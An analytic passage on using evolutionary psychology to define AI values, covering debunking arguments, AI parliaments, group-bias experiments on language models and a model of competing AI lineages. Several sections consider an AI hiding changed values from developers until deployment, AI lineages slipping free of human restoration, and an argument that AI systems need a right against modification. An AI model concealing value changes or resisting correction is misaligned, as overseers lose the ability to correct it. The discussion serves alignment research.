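The people of Ding county could not have supplied the limits that a norm-learning system needs, so a designer might look for those limits in what all humans share. Dearnaley (2025), in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, makes an unusually full case for this and proposes that AI systems take their definition of human values from natural selection. Several philosophers draw almost the opposite lesson from the same history and think a value's origin in selection is a reason to trust it less.

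### Evolved preferences as the target

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment on the forum LessWrong, offers his proposal as an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition, an idea that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2004. An AI following Yudkowsky's idea would predict what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wish they were, then act on the wishes that converged across humanity. For example, someone who wants to clear a forest for farmland might change her mind on learning that rain would soon wash the soil away. Dearnaley finds the procedure too vague to stake humanity's survival on. Nobody knows whether the wishes would converge, or whether they could converge on more than one result.

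Dearnaley would define human values as people's evolved preferences about outcomes. Some are simple, such as liking flowers and a temperature of about 24°C. Others concern how to live together. A person may want all the money in every bank vault in town, but people have also evolved compromises that make society possible, and under those compromises most of the money belongs to somebody else. Dearnaley regards an AI as a tool, which should serve its makers as a dam serves the beavers that built it. A dam serves one family, but humans live in large groups of non-relatives whose members, he argues, expect equal consideration. Trade has joined nearly all humans into a single group, so he concludes that an AI should serve everyone.

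Evolved preferences do not settle every question. A utility function gives each outcome a score, so it can compare any two. According to Dearnaley, evolved preferences supply only a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others open. Take human extinction (E), a society that puts individual freedom first (F) and a society that puts social cohesion first (C). Nearly everyone prefers both societies to extinction, but people have no shared preference between the two. Without ties, there are six ways to rank the three outcomes from best to worst:

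FCE, CFE, FEC, CEF, EFC, ECF.

Only the rankings FCE and CFE put extinction last, and an AI with either one would count as aligned. If people who grew up in danger reliably preferred cohesion, and this tendency were an adaptation, the definition would include it as a conditional preference.

Dearnaley's proposal is meant for a time when developers already trust their AI systems enough to let them study human values. The systems would do most of the science. He concedes that much of evolutionary psychology currently consists of "plausible just-so-hypotheses", and he thinks the systems would more or less have to complete the field. His proposal defines the target but doesn't describe it in detail.

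Leaving the science until later is reasonable where more experiments could supply the missing evidence. AI systems could, for example, help run the sibling survey in a hundred societies. They could do less about Subrena Smith's matching problem, which more experiments on living people would not solve.

The definition could also leave out things that people care about deeply. Many past societies accepted slavery, so the finished science would quite likely show that the modern horror of it is a cultural achievement. In that case, the horror would not count as a human value under Dearnaley's definition, and an AI could oppose slavery only if some other evolved preference, such as fairness, ruled it out. Dearnaley's follow-up, *Constitutional AI Alignment* (2026), drafts principles for training AI systems and counts learned attitudes, including the modern rejection of slavery, among the things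 that people value. That list is better, but a value no longer has to be a product of natural selection to be on it.

Fairness is a shaky basis for extending an AI's concern to everybody, which is how Dearnaley uses it. He says that researchers have documented fairness in several social primates, but the pooled animal data from Ritov and colleagues did not support that claim.

### Tribalism, dominance and the replies

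One commenter on the 2025 post objected that copying human values into an AI would not make it safe, because human motives include ambition and a taste for dominance, which could be more dangerous in a powerful system than a survival instinct. Dearnaley replied that he wants AI to serve human values, not to share every human motive. Most people believe that nobody may kill a human being, and they hold this most strongly about their own lives. An aligned AI would keep the general rule but drop the special interest in itself, because it is neither human nor alive.

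That distinction is sensible, but evolutionary psychology does not require it. Selection produced both the self-concern and the rule, and the designer keeps only one of them because of what the AI is for.

The same commenter argued that evolved values favour "my tribe", and that concern for all humanity is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley agreed that this was true of life on the savannah, but said that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear weapons, it makes sense to treat the whole species, along with its pets, as the tribe. The commenter replied that technologically advanced groups are destroying one another anyway.

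Developers could also skip human values and train directly for what they want, as breeders select gentle dogs. Dearnaley warmly agreed, because he thinks the possibility of training a selfless system separates AI from anything that evolved. A selfless system still has to know what people like. An AI that plans cities, for instance, should know that people like parks, though it could learn this by asking them.

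*Constitutional AI Alignment* describes AI as part of humanity's biological equipment. A reader of the draft objected that, on this view, an AI might sterilise everyone, make them immortal, and then raise genetically modified children whose wishes were easier to satisfy. The reply was that evolutionary fitness rules this out. Yet the draft also says the AI should serve people's aims rather than their fitness, because maximising fitness might mean turning people into bacteria, which could exist in far greater numbers. An AI that uses fitness to rule out sterilisation and human aims to rule out bacteria needs a further standard for choosing between them, presumably what people would agree to.

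Dearnaley avoids the gap between "is" and "ought" by making no claim about moral truth. In *Evolution and Ethics* (2024), he uses "ought" as an engineer does in saying that a bridge ought to have a certain kind of beam. He argues that AI should give people what they want, so even for him an evolved value belongs in an AI because people have it, not because it evolved. That argument applies just as well to something people learned to want at school.

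### The case that selection undermines values

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, asks why people value what they do rather than the many other things they might have valued. Nearly everyone thinks we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and hardly anyone thinks altruism deserves punishment. Natural selection offers an explanation, since creatures that saw kinship as a reason to attack would have left few descendants. In Street's account, selection acted on tendencies simpler than whole judgements, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, and humans later added language and reflection.

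Her target is moral realism, the view that some moral truths hold whatever anyone's attitudes may be. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection greatly influenced the content of human values.
2. Selection favoured values that led to more descendants, whether or not those values were true.
3. If moral truths are independent of our attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched them.
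4. We have no good reason to believe in that coincidence.
5. Therefore, if moral truths are independent of our attitudes, we have no good reason to trust our values.

A realist could reply that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths. Street thinks this is poor science, because we can explain why caring for children spread without assuming that it is morally right. She rejects realism and holds that truths about value depend on what people value. A designer who agrees with her can still use human values, so the argument is mainly a problem for designers who want an AI to follow moral truths that don't depend on what people value.

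The philosopher Richard Joyce reached a more sceptical conclusion the same year. If you learned that your belief that baobabs are native to Australia came from a pill designed to produce it, the belief might still be true (one species does grow wild there), but you would have lost your reason for holding it. Joyce thinks evolution did something similar with morality. He argues that if selection and upbringing fully explain why people believe in guilt and fairness, we don't need moral truths to explain those beliefs, just as we don't need witches to explain why people believed in witches, and we should suspend judgement.

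The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. David Copp holds that moral truths concern what lets a society meet its needs, such as peace and stable cooperation. Selection for getting along with others would then have pushed human values roughly towards the truth. Street answers that Copp's theory appeals to him because he has evolved intuitions, so it is unsurprising that the theory agrees with them. The same answer applies to David Enoch's suggestion that survival is good and that values promoting it are therefore mostly right.

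A better reply is to question the first premise. A person who condemns human trafficking can point to the suffering it causes and the rights it violates. Perhaps she believes it is wrong because she understands these reasons, and not because selection pushed her towards the belief. Street says that such reflection only uses some contaminated values to check others, but this assumes that all our values are contaminated, which is what she needs to show. Vavova argues in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* that we cannot discover that we are probably wrong about morality without assuming something about what is right. So if we do have reason to worry, we can use that knowledge to correct ourselves.

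### Debunking one value at a time

A local debunking argument applies to only one kind of value. Isaac Wiegman has used one against retribution. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that selection explains why people favour themselves, their families and their friends, but that impartial concern for everyone's welfare comes from reason. François Jaquet traces the belief that humans matter more than other animals to tribal feeling, and concludes that the belief is unjustified.

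These arguments are more tempting to designers because each would change a particular choice and none requires giving up on morality. But Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, points out that a local argument depends on the same reasoning as the global one, so anyone who uses it against partiality must explain why it does not also undermine impartial benevolence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this difficult by describing a way such benevolence could have evolved. If our ancestors lived in small groups and seldom met outsiders, a fairly indiscriminate sympathy would have done them little harm, and selection could have favoured it. Reflection might later have turned that sympathy into impartial benevolence. This account is unproven, but many evolutionary accounts of partiality have not been established in any detail either.

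Some claims that evolution discredits a particular moral judgement can at least be tested. The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene suggests that people object to pushing the man in the footbridge version of the trolley problem because of an old alarm response to close-up violence. If people still object when a switch works a lever that knocks the man off, close-up violence is not the explanation, and this attempt to discredit their judgement fails.

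An evolutionary explanation of species bias can be used to defend that bias or to challenge it. Dearnaley thinks that moral concern evolved as a way of cooperating with other evolved creatures, so extending it to a well-aligned AI is a mistake, like trying to drink from a mirage. He also warns that if each ant counted for as much as a person, people would have to give up everything for the ants. Dale and Saad (2024) argue in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* that a similar history could count in favour of digital minds. If people dismiss the interests of such minds only because their ancestors had no chance to cooperate with them, that dismissal is not evidence about whether those interests matter. Neither history can settle whether an AI can suffer, and one of Dearnaley's commenters insisted that suffering matters wherever it occurs.

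### Three kinds of trouble for alignment

Michael Dale and Bradford Saad say that anyone aligning an AI has to deal with debunking arguments, because even an unsound one can reduce a designer's confidence or change the AI's views. They do not say that these arguments succeed.

The most basic problem is that there may be no suitable values to give an AI. Suppose an engineer has good, though misleading, evidence that selection has made all human values deeply mistaken. She would have no good reason to load her own values into a powerful system. Telling it to follow "the true moral theory" wouldn't help, because her judgment that a system should follow such a theory is also one of her suspect values. Dale and Saad think arguments this sweeping are the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject a clever argument than to give up most of what one believes.

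Adopting Street's view of moral truth would not remove the problem entirely. Suppose moral truth is whatever people would accept after fully informed reflection. A man who thinks wasting food is always wrong might drop that belief after learning how it evolved. Its evolutionary origin would then be evidence against the belief, even though moral truth depends on people's attitudes.

Debunking could also rule out some values, give others less weight, or bring back views that a designer had dismissed. If an AI is meant to follow human preferences, people may want it to consider where their preferences came from. If it is meant to follow the result of a vote, debunking could affect who votes. Dale and Saad suggest that a procedure might exclude people whose preferences are thoroughly based on discredited beliefs about outsiders. That would give a great deal of power to whoever judges the evolutionary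 evidence, as with the company that wanted to discount its raters' severity.

How much a loss of confidence matters depends on how a designer handles moral uncertainty. Suppose a farming plan would benefit people by 10 units and harm animals by 30. A designer is 80% sure that only people count. If she weighs each view by its probability, the plan is worth

10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4.

After reading Jaquet, she is only 60% sure, and the plan is worth

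10 − 0.4 × 30 = −2.

She should now reject the plan. A designer who always follows the more probable view would approve it both times, no matter how badly it would treat animals if the other view were right. Weighing the views seems wiser, but it requires measuring harm in the same units under both, which is hard to justify.

The last problem is that an AI might leave training with good values, then abandon them when it encounters a debunking argument after deployment. Developers could try to remove such arguments from its training text, but the premises are scattered throughout biology and philosophy, and a capable system could put them together. It might also notice the gaps and infer that someone was hiding a good reason to change its values.

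Training a system to accept every debunking argument would be disastrous, so it would have to learn which ones to accept, and it might learn the wrong lesson. A system that learned to give up species bias because of its tribal origins might stop treating friends and family as important for the same reason. It might look for arguments that would leave it with values that are easier to satisfy. It might also reason that its own values came from humans who were not reliably tracking the truth. If it expected developers to reverse any change they noticed in its values, it would have a reason to hide the change until deployment.

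Dale and Saad report no experiment in which any of this happened. People who find a debunking argument convincing mostly seem to go on loving their children, and a trained system might likewise keep its values. This is easy enough to test by giving models a series of such arguments and then checking what they do as well as what they say. Until then, Dale and Saad's advice to make systems respond too little rather than too much is sound, because a bad response to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, and a good response cannot make an already dangerous AI safe.

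### An AI parliament

Dale and Saad propose getting this caution by giving power to a group of AI systems with different outlooks instead of to any one of them. The group would act only when a majority, or all, of its members voted to. An argument that persuades one member should leave another unconvinced, so a bad argument would usually lead to no action. Human overseers could replace members and veto decisions.

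One proposed test uses three copies of GPT-4, trained to reason respectively as a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common sense. Each copy receives invented evidence that people think early death is bad only because of an evolutionary accident. The three then vote, as a parliament, on whether to kill a person, who is in fact imaginary, in exchange for a slightly larger budget. The killing requires a unanimous vote, so the parliament passes the test if at least one copy votes no.

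The design depends on the members making different mistakes. Suppose each has a 10% chance of falling for a bad argument. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three fall for it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

But three copies of one model have the same training. If 5% of bad arguments fool all three for that reason, the parliament fails at least 50 times as often as the calculation suggests. Members trained by different companies on different datasets would be better, though much of the text in those datasets would still overlap.

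Requiring unanimity also blocks good proposals. If each member independently approves 90% of good proposals, three members together approve about 73% of them and ten members only about 35%. Inaction can be dangerous too, and Dale and Saad give the example of driving on a motorway, where a parliament that failed to agree could cause a crash. They also worry that members who debate might collude or fall into groupthink. And a parliament preserves any error that its members share from the start, so one convened in Ding county in 1889 might well have kept foot-binding.

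### The premise that both arguments need

Dearnaley would give an AI a value because selection produced it, and a debunker would distrust the value for the same reason, so both have to show that selection did produce it. Street is as frank about this as Dearnaley, calling her evolutionary claims "speculations" and saying that her argument shows what would follow if they were roughly right.

Weak evidence that a value evolved therefore weakens both arguments. The experiments on punishment by bystanders give little support to the idea that people evolved an urge to punish on behalf of strangers, so a designer should neither add such an urge to a list of human values nor dismiss people's wish for punishment as an evolutionary relic. Strong evidence makes the two sides disagree more. Parental care has the best evidence of any value considered so far, so Dearnaley should count it among the safest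 values to include, and a debunker should count it among the most suspect. Yet hardly anyone would want an AI to treat love for one's children as the human value that most needs correcting. This suggests that people's willingness to give up a value depends on something other than its origin.

Both sides could make their arguments without appealing to natural selection. Dearnaley could include whatever nearly everybody wants, regardless of why they want it. A debunker could appeal to culture, since conformity and punishment can also spread a norm whether or not it is right. These versions need less evidence about the Pleistocene, but they give up the claim that evolutionary history is especially relevant to which values an AI should have.

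### Mismatch as a reason to revise a value

Evolutionary mismatch seems to let designers take a middle course, keeping evolved values in general and revising those that work badly today. Dearnaley's example is the taste for sugar and fat, which helped our ancestors survive lean times and now contributes to diabetes and heart disease. He imagines AI systems considering whether to respect the taste, serve the preferences people would have if they were fully adapted to modern life, or develop better weight-loss drugs so that the question matters less.

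Dearnaley admits that evolutionary psychology does not answer this. He looks instead at what societies do. They mostly leave people alone when little is at stake, and use warning labels and social pressure when the danger is greater. For serious cases, he wants AI systems to discuss with us what we would want if we knew more and thought faster, which brings back much of coherent extrapolated volition. When a commenter pointed this out, he accepted that the word "alternative" in his title was an oversimplification.

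Poor adaptation to the present is not in itself a reason to change a value. A man whose desires were perfectly adapted to modern conditions, in the biological sense, might spend his life trying to persuade sperm banks to accept him as a donor. People want to control their taste for sugar because they also want to stay healthy. A mismatch between evolved desires and modern conditions can explain why two of a person's wishes conflict, but the person has to decide which matters more.

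A mismatch claim also needs more evidence than a debunking argument, because it depends on what the value evolved to do. The debunker has to show only that selection influenced the value without tracking the truth.

### In-group favouritism and a flood shelter

A river floods a town and the village on the opposite bank. The town council runs a shelter with 100 places, but 90 townspeople and 60 villagers need a place. The council asks an AI assistant to draw up a list of who gets in. In a survey, most townspeople say that locals should come first.

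On Dearnaley's definition, favouring one's own group may well be a human value. But the villagers favour their own group too, which leads them to support the opposite list. The shared preference for "my group" therefore gives no common ranking of the two lists, just as shared preferences gave no ranking of freedom and cohesion. To rank the lists, Dearnaley has to add that everyone now belongs to one group, which he argues mainly from the danger of war. That danger may be a good reason to treat the villagers equally, but it would be just as good a reason if favouritism were entirely learned.

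A debunker would say that selection favoured group loyalty because it helped our ancestors, not because outsiders matter less. If so, the townspeople's feeling that villagers matter less should count for little. But the villagers might still not have an equal claim, because the townspeople may have paid for the shelter through their taxes, which has nothing to do with tribal feeling. An assistant that took the debunking too far could make the mistake Dale and Saad describe and split up families because attachment to relatives also evolved.

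The mismatch view depends on why favouritism evolved, which the survey cannot show. If it evolved to direct help towards people who would return it, the villagers qualify, since they will live across the river for years, and excluding them would be a misfire. If it evolved for competing with neighbours over scarce resources, a shelter with too few places is the kind of situation it suited, and there is no mismatch to correct.

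Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell propose a more flexible account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They think humans evolved to be tribal when outsiders seem threatening, for example because of disease or competition, and more inclusive otherwise. Politicians can exploit this by making outsiders look dangerous. If Buchanan and Powell are right, a survey taken the morning after rumours of looting partly reflects people's reaction to the rumours. The council should ask again when people are calmer, and the assistant should not repeat unconfirmed reports about the villagers. Experiments on how frightening news affects generosity could support the same precautions without any claim about evolution.

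The council still has to decide what gives someone a claim to a bed. It might put the sick and the very young first, keep them with their families, and put people who can stay with friends on higher ground last. It could defend that order to people on both banks of the river without mentioning how human morality evolved.

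## Applying evolutionary claims to trained models

An evolutionary claim about human brains can predict what a model does even if it doesn't explain why the model does it. The assistant that draws up the flood shelter's list has no family on either bank and no ancestors who fought over dry ground. It could still favour the townspeople because it learned from text written by people, who tend to favour their own side.

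### What training changes

Natural selection works through whole lives. A gene that makes its carriers more generous spreads only if they end up with more descendants. Gradient descent, the algorithm behind most AI training, adjusts a single network directly. For each of the network's internal numbers, it calculates how fast the error on the current examples would rise if that number rose, then moves the number a small step the other way. If the number is 0.50, the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new value is

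0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48.

A training algorithm adjusts billions of a model's parameters at once. Developers can reward a model for giving everything away even if this doesn't benefit the model, whereas a gene with that effect would disappear. Training could therefore produce a model with traits that could not have evolved in a living creature. But both processes can favour a simpler substitute for a trait if it does equally well, as when a model learns to sound honest instead of being honest.

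A model has no relatives either, and kin selection gives no reason to expect its running copies to favour one another unless doing so starts to affect which models get copied. The copies contain identical numbers, which might suggest a relatedness of 1, but Hamilton's rule applies only when helping a relative leaves more copies of the helper's genes. A developer normally runs as many copies of a model as its customers need, whether or not the copies help one another. A model may still advise a mother to put her own child first, because mothers often do so in the human writing it was trained on.

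Copying also weakens the partner-choice explanation of fairness for trained models. A neighbour who gives too little loses his partner and bears the loss himself. When a customer leaves an assistant, the developer bears the loss and decides what to change. Making the assistant more flattering may win customers back as easily as making it fairer. Models can still learn human habits of sharing from text.

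Reciprocity requires players to recognise past partners, which a model that starts every conversation afresh cannot do. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested the effect of memory by showing models between 0 and 80 past rounds of repeated games. In one game, two cooperators earned 200 points each, two defectors earned 100 each, and a player who defected on a cooperator earned 300. With those payoffs, players who remember past rounds can sustain cooperation if each round counts for more than half as much as the one before. In the experiment, it counted for 99% as much. Yet showing the models more past rounds weakened their intention to cooperate.

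The effect of punishment did not carry over to models either. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), language models played a public goods game with 20 tokens per round. When people can punish one another, their contributions in the final round rise by about 12 tokens, but the models' contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. Being punished in one round also had almost no effect on how much a model punished in the next, so there was no sign of the revenge that Herrmann and colleagues suspected in some cities. A developer could therefore not have relied on fines to keep a team of these agents cooperative, even though fines work on people.

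### Group bias inherited from text

A model can acquire a human disposition from pretraining without facing the pressures that produced it in humans. The best-documented example is favouring one's own group. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had 56 models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". They collected about 2,000 sentences from each model and used a separate program to classify them as positive, neutral or negative.

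Among models trained only to predict text, the odds of a positive sentence were 1.93 times as high after "We are" as after "They are". If 40% of the "They are" sentences were positive, for example, about 56% of the "We are" sentences would be. The odds of a negative sentence were 2.15 times as high after "They are". In human text of the kind used for pretraining, the two ratios were 1.68 and 1.69. Models also trained to follow instructions generally showed less bias. When Hu and colleagues compared models of the same size, this training was associated with less hostility to "them" but no clear reduction in warmth towards "us".

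Hu and colleagues then trained some of the models further on tweets by American partisans. The odds ratio for positive "We are" sentences rose from 1.86 to 4.61, and the ratio for negative "They are" sentences rose from 1.82 to 6.50. They repeated the training on one small model, GPT-2, after filtering the tweets. Removing half of the sentences that praised "us" or attacked "them" made little difference. Removing all of both kinds brought the bias down to about the original model's level or lower.

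The measure is crude because many web pages that begin "We are" are company advertisements, and "they" may refer to a band the writer loves. But the filtering experiment shows that training text alone can produce the bias and that changing the text can reduce it. The bias can therefore be explained without assuming that the models have an instinct for coalitions.

Removing the bias after training is harder. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) traced it to a small set of connections in GPT-2 and Llama models. Altering those connections reduced the bias but substantially worsened the models' performance on general language tests.

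The models that Hu and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested later ones, 15 from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Eight copies of a model, divided into two groups with arbitrary names, spent ten rounds sharing out points. Each copy then made further decisions about dividing ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other.

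When the models couldn't keep any points for themselves, most strongly favoured their own group on the basis of a group name alone. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own group 9.57 more points than the other. The gap fell to 2.25 when it could keep some points, but grew by 7.75 when it saw ten rounds in which each group had favoured itself. Three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, split the points almost evenly both times.

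That looks like good news until the history changes. Chen also gave the models invented records of the ten rounds and measured how many more points they then gave their own side:

| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had split evenly | Own group had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 |
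| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 |

Astra and Sonnet were fair because everyone around them was fair. Opus copied generosity towards the other group but mostly did not copy favouritism. Chen concludes that the models conformed to the behaviour they had seen and had no fixed preference for their own group. The points bought nothing, so keeping them was only a nominal loss, and in weaker models the size of the effect depended on the prompt's wording. Still, the council with the flood shelter has a practical reason to be careful about showing its assistant last year's lists, because if those put locals first, the assistant may do the same.

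### Training with moral rewards

Developers can also train cooperation directly. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b, a small Google model, over 1,000 episodes of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They compared two moral rewards. The duty-based reward subtracted 3 whenever the model defected against a partner who had just cooperated. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs.

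The utilitarian and duty-based rewards treat a defecting partner differently. Suppose two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the partner gets nothing. If the partner is going to defect, cooperating gives the pair a total of 4 and defecting gives them 2, so the utilitarian reward favours cooperating even with a partner who always defects. The duty-based reward does not penalise defecting against a partner who has just defected, so the model can either retaliate or forgive.

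Tennant and colleagues found that moral rewards could make a model abandon a selfish strategy it had already learned. They also tested four other games, and some of the moral strategies carried over. In evolutionary theory, cooperation between strangers has to benefit those who cooperate, for example because they will probably meet again, whereas here it only had to earn a reward that the researchers had written. The results are encouraging, but choosing between two moves in a small game is much easier than recognising betrayal in a business negotiation. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that language-model agents often failed to behave morally when doing so was against their own interests, even if the prompt described the situation in moral terms.

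Some developers may prefer to train on examples. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) generated examples from formulas for a selfish player and a moral one, and trained GPT-4o on them. The moral player, called *homo moralis*, maximises

(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player did the same.

The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to the moral question "what if everyone did this?" With the payoffs above, defecting on a cooperator is worth 4(1 − κ) + κ = 4 − 3κ to the moral player, and cooperating is worth 3. The moral player therefore cooperates if κ is above one third.

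The formula comes from evolutionary theory. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull showed in 2013 that selection can favour the preferences it describes when similar individuals tend to meet, with κ matching the strength of that tendency. A developer who uses the formula has no reason to use that value of κ, because how often ancestral cooperators met one another is irrelevant to how much a model should care about a customer.

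### Simulated hunter-gatherers

Some researchers use language models to study how morality evolved. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a text-based world in which agents gather plants, hunt, share food, rob, fight and have children. Each run began with eight agents, two of each of four moral types. Universal agents cared about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who shared their moral concern, kin-focused agents about family, and selfish agents about themselves. Children inherited their parents' type. Most of the agents were versions of GPT-5-mini, and the main experiment had 20 runs. The table gives the number of runs in which each type still had living members at step 80.

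| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival and that universal kindness does best when judging others is hard, because nobody mistakes a universal agent for an enemy. The first conclusion fits the table fairly well, but the second rests on very few runs. Universal agents survived all four runs with hidden types, but they survived 12 of the 20 runs overall, and with a 60% chance of survival in every setting they would survive all four about 13% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also count the setting with less time to talk as support, although reciprocal agents did slightly better there.

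A larger problem is that language models have learned from human writing about morality. Their training text is full of stories in which selfish people come to a bad end, and it probably includes the work of Trivers and Hamilton. A model prompted to play a selfish hunter among generous ones can base what happens next on those stories. The simulation may then reproduce what people already believe about the evolution of morality, so its agreement with existing theories would not be independent evidence for them. The simple creatures that Ackley and Littman simulated in 1991 had not learned from human writing.

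Chen cites an audit in which 90% of studies of language-model societies broke at least one principle of validity. Researchers could improve the designs by replacing words such as "selfish" with neutral descriptions, or by changing the rules so that following the story's familiar moral would lead to failure, then seeing whether the agents adapt. Even then, these simulations could show only how certain strategies fare under certain rules. The agents learned to reason about loyalty and betrayal from human writing, so their behavior could not show that humans acquired their morality in the same way.

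### Would AI systems converge on cooperative norms?

*Against Coercion* argues that if many AI systems have to live alongside one another and people, they might arrive at cooperative norms much as social animals did. It compares this to sharks and dolphins separately evolving streamlined bodies. A group whose members kill one another tends to die out, so any social species is likely to end up with a rule against such killing. Models start with an advantage, because they absorb moral patterns from human text and developers add more in post-training.

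*Against Coercion* recognises that an AI able to rewrite itself could delete its moral sense. It replies, much as Hinton does in his argument about the pill, that an AI that truly identified with its values would refuse to delete them. It adds that this will happen only if AI systems are free agents with legal rights, including a right not to have others modify them without consent, because a system under threat would merely pretend to share human values.

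*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) provides a way to test the comparison with evolution. In its mathematical model, lineages of AI systems compete to be copied. A system can spend a fraction c of its resources helping people, which Lo and Zhao call alignment, or spend everything on copying itself. Helping people makes the whole world richer, but rival lineages benefit too, so it gives the helpers no advantage.

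Alignment can still spread because copies of a model tend to fail together. In each generation there is a probability p of a shock, such as a fault in shared software, after which most copies need someone to restore them. People restore a helpful system with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. A lineage can also restore itself, with a capacity h measured as a fraction of what people can do. If people offer nothing except restoration, selection favours a lineage that behaves helpfully this fraction of the time:

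p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1),

or never, if the result is negative. With a 2% chance of a shock and a cost of 10%, this gives:

| People's accuracy (s) | Self-restoration (h) | Helpful behaviour favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0% |

Even with perfect human judgement, helpful behaviour disappears once the lineage can do about a fifth of what people can do to restore it.

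Dependence on restoration isn't the only thing that can sustain alignment. People can also reward helpful systems in normal times, with computing power or money. If B is the reward as a fraction of a system's normal output, selection favours complete alignment whenever

(2s − 1) × B ≥ c.

Lo and Zhao point out that this resembles Hamilton's rule, with people's accuracy in place of relatedness. If people are 90% accurate and helping costs 10%, a reward of 12.5% is enough to offset that cost. Targeted rewards could therefore create a pressure for AI systems to care about people, which kin selection could not.

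Rewards for helpful systems may not last, because checking which systems deserve support takes effort and everyone benefits from the result, so people have a reason to leave the checking to others. Strong penalties don't solve the problem, since imperfect checks can favour systems that merely look helpful.

This model undermines the convergence argument at two points. Cooperative norms that benefit everybody don't necessarily spread, because lineages that ignore them benefit too. And refusing the pill protects only the system that refuses it. If another lineage accidentally loses its concern for people and grows faster because of it, it will eventually outnumber the lineage that refused. Legal rights could make this worse, since a system that could own its servers would probably be better at restoring itself.

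Nobody has measured p, c, s or h for real AI systems, so the percentages only illustrate how the argument works. Developers also currently choose which AI models to build and copy, which is closer to breeding than to natural selection. The argument is most relevant to a future in which developers have lost much of that control.

### Where developers get the values they train

Developers' own accounts of the values they want their models to have hardly depend on evolutionary theory. The sources Anthropic named for its 2023 Claude constitution included the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and DeepMind's rules for its Sparrow chatbot. In a much longer version published in January 2026, the company appeals to humanity's moral traditions and its record of culture, history and philosophy. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, consists largely of rules about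 whose instructions take priority and how models should behave by default. In 2025 the company compared it with the views of about 1,000 people and revised some of it.

Neither company bases its list of values on research into how morality evolved, and neither seems to have lost much by this. For example, both ask their models to be honest, a requirement that does not follow from Curry's seven kinds of morality.

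### How to treat a user who has lied

Suppose a man asks an assistant to write him a job reference, saying that his former manager has agreed to sign it. Once he has the letter, he mentions that the manager knows nothing about it. He then asks for help revising for his driving theory test, and for a second reference from another manager who, he says, really has agreed. The developer has to decide how the assistant should respond.

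Many people would be angry and refuse both requests. If Sell and colleagues are right, that anger would serve to make the man take their interests more seriously in future. But the assistant has lost nothing by the lie, and the people at risk are the managers and whoever reads the letters. The lie is still useful to the assistant as evidence that this man's claims are less reliable than they seemed.

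The developer first hires people to write examples of good replies, and has to choose whose point of view they should take. In experiments by Pedersen and colleagues, people retaliated when a stranger insulted them but did not punish someone for insulting another stranger. Writers who imagine replying to someone who lied to them will probably be harsher than writers who imagine replying to someone who lied to another person, so the developer should ask writers to imagine the second situation. This finding from evolutionary psychology changes the developer's choice, but it would do so equally if the reaction were learned rather than evolved.

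Some writers may still refuse to help with the driving test. The developer should try to remove all of these refusals, since Hu and colleagues found that removing half of the biased sentences achieved little. They studied a small model and a different bias, so the developer should also check the trained assistant.

Reciprocity explains the appeal of a principle such as "Treat users as they treat you." But if the assistant forgets each conversation, a user who lies can escape any penalty by opening a new one, so the rule would mostly punish people who admit to a lie and carry on talking. If the assistant remembers its users, the threat of losing its help might keep some of them honest. In that case, the mathematics of repeated games would change the choice of principle, however human morality evolved.

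The principle also has to cover apologies. With only their training to guide them, models vary in how readily they forgive. In Chen's experiments, some agents were mistreated by two members of their own group. Fifteen rounds later, agents running on the stronger models still gave those two almost none of the ten points, even after receiving an apology or getting their points back. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent retaliated against an opponent's betrayal but cooperated again in the next round, when the opponent backed down.

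According to the bargaining theory of anger, an apology works by promising to give the victim's interests more weight. If so, an apology to the assistant should not be enough to get the second reference, because the managers' interests are at stake. If the developer's records showed that users who apologise seldom lie again, that would be a better reason to believe them, regardless of what apologies evolved to do.

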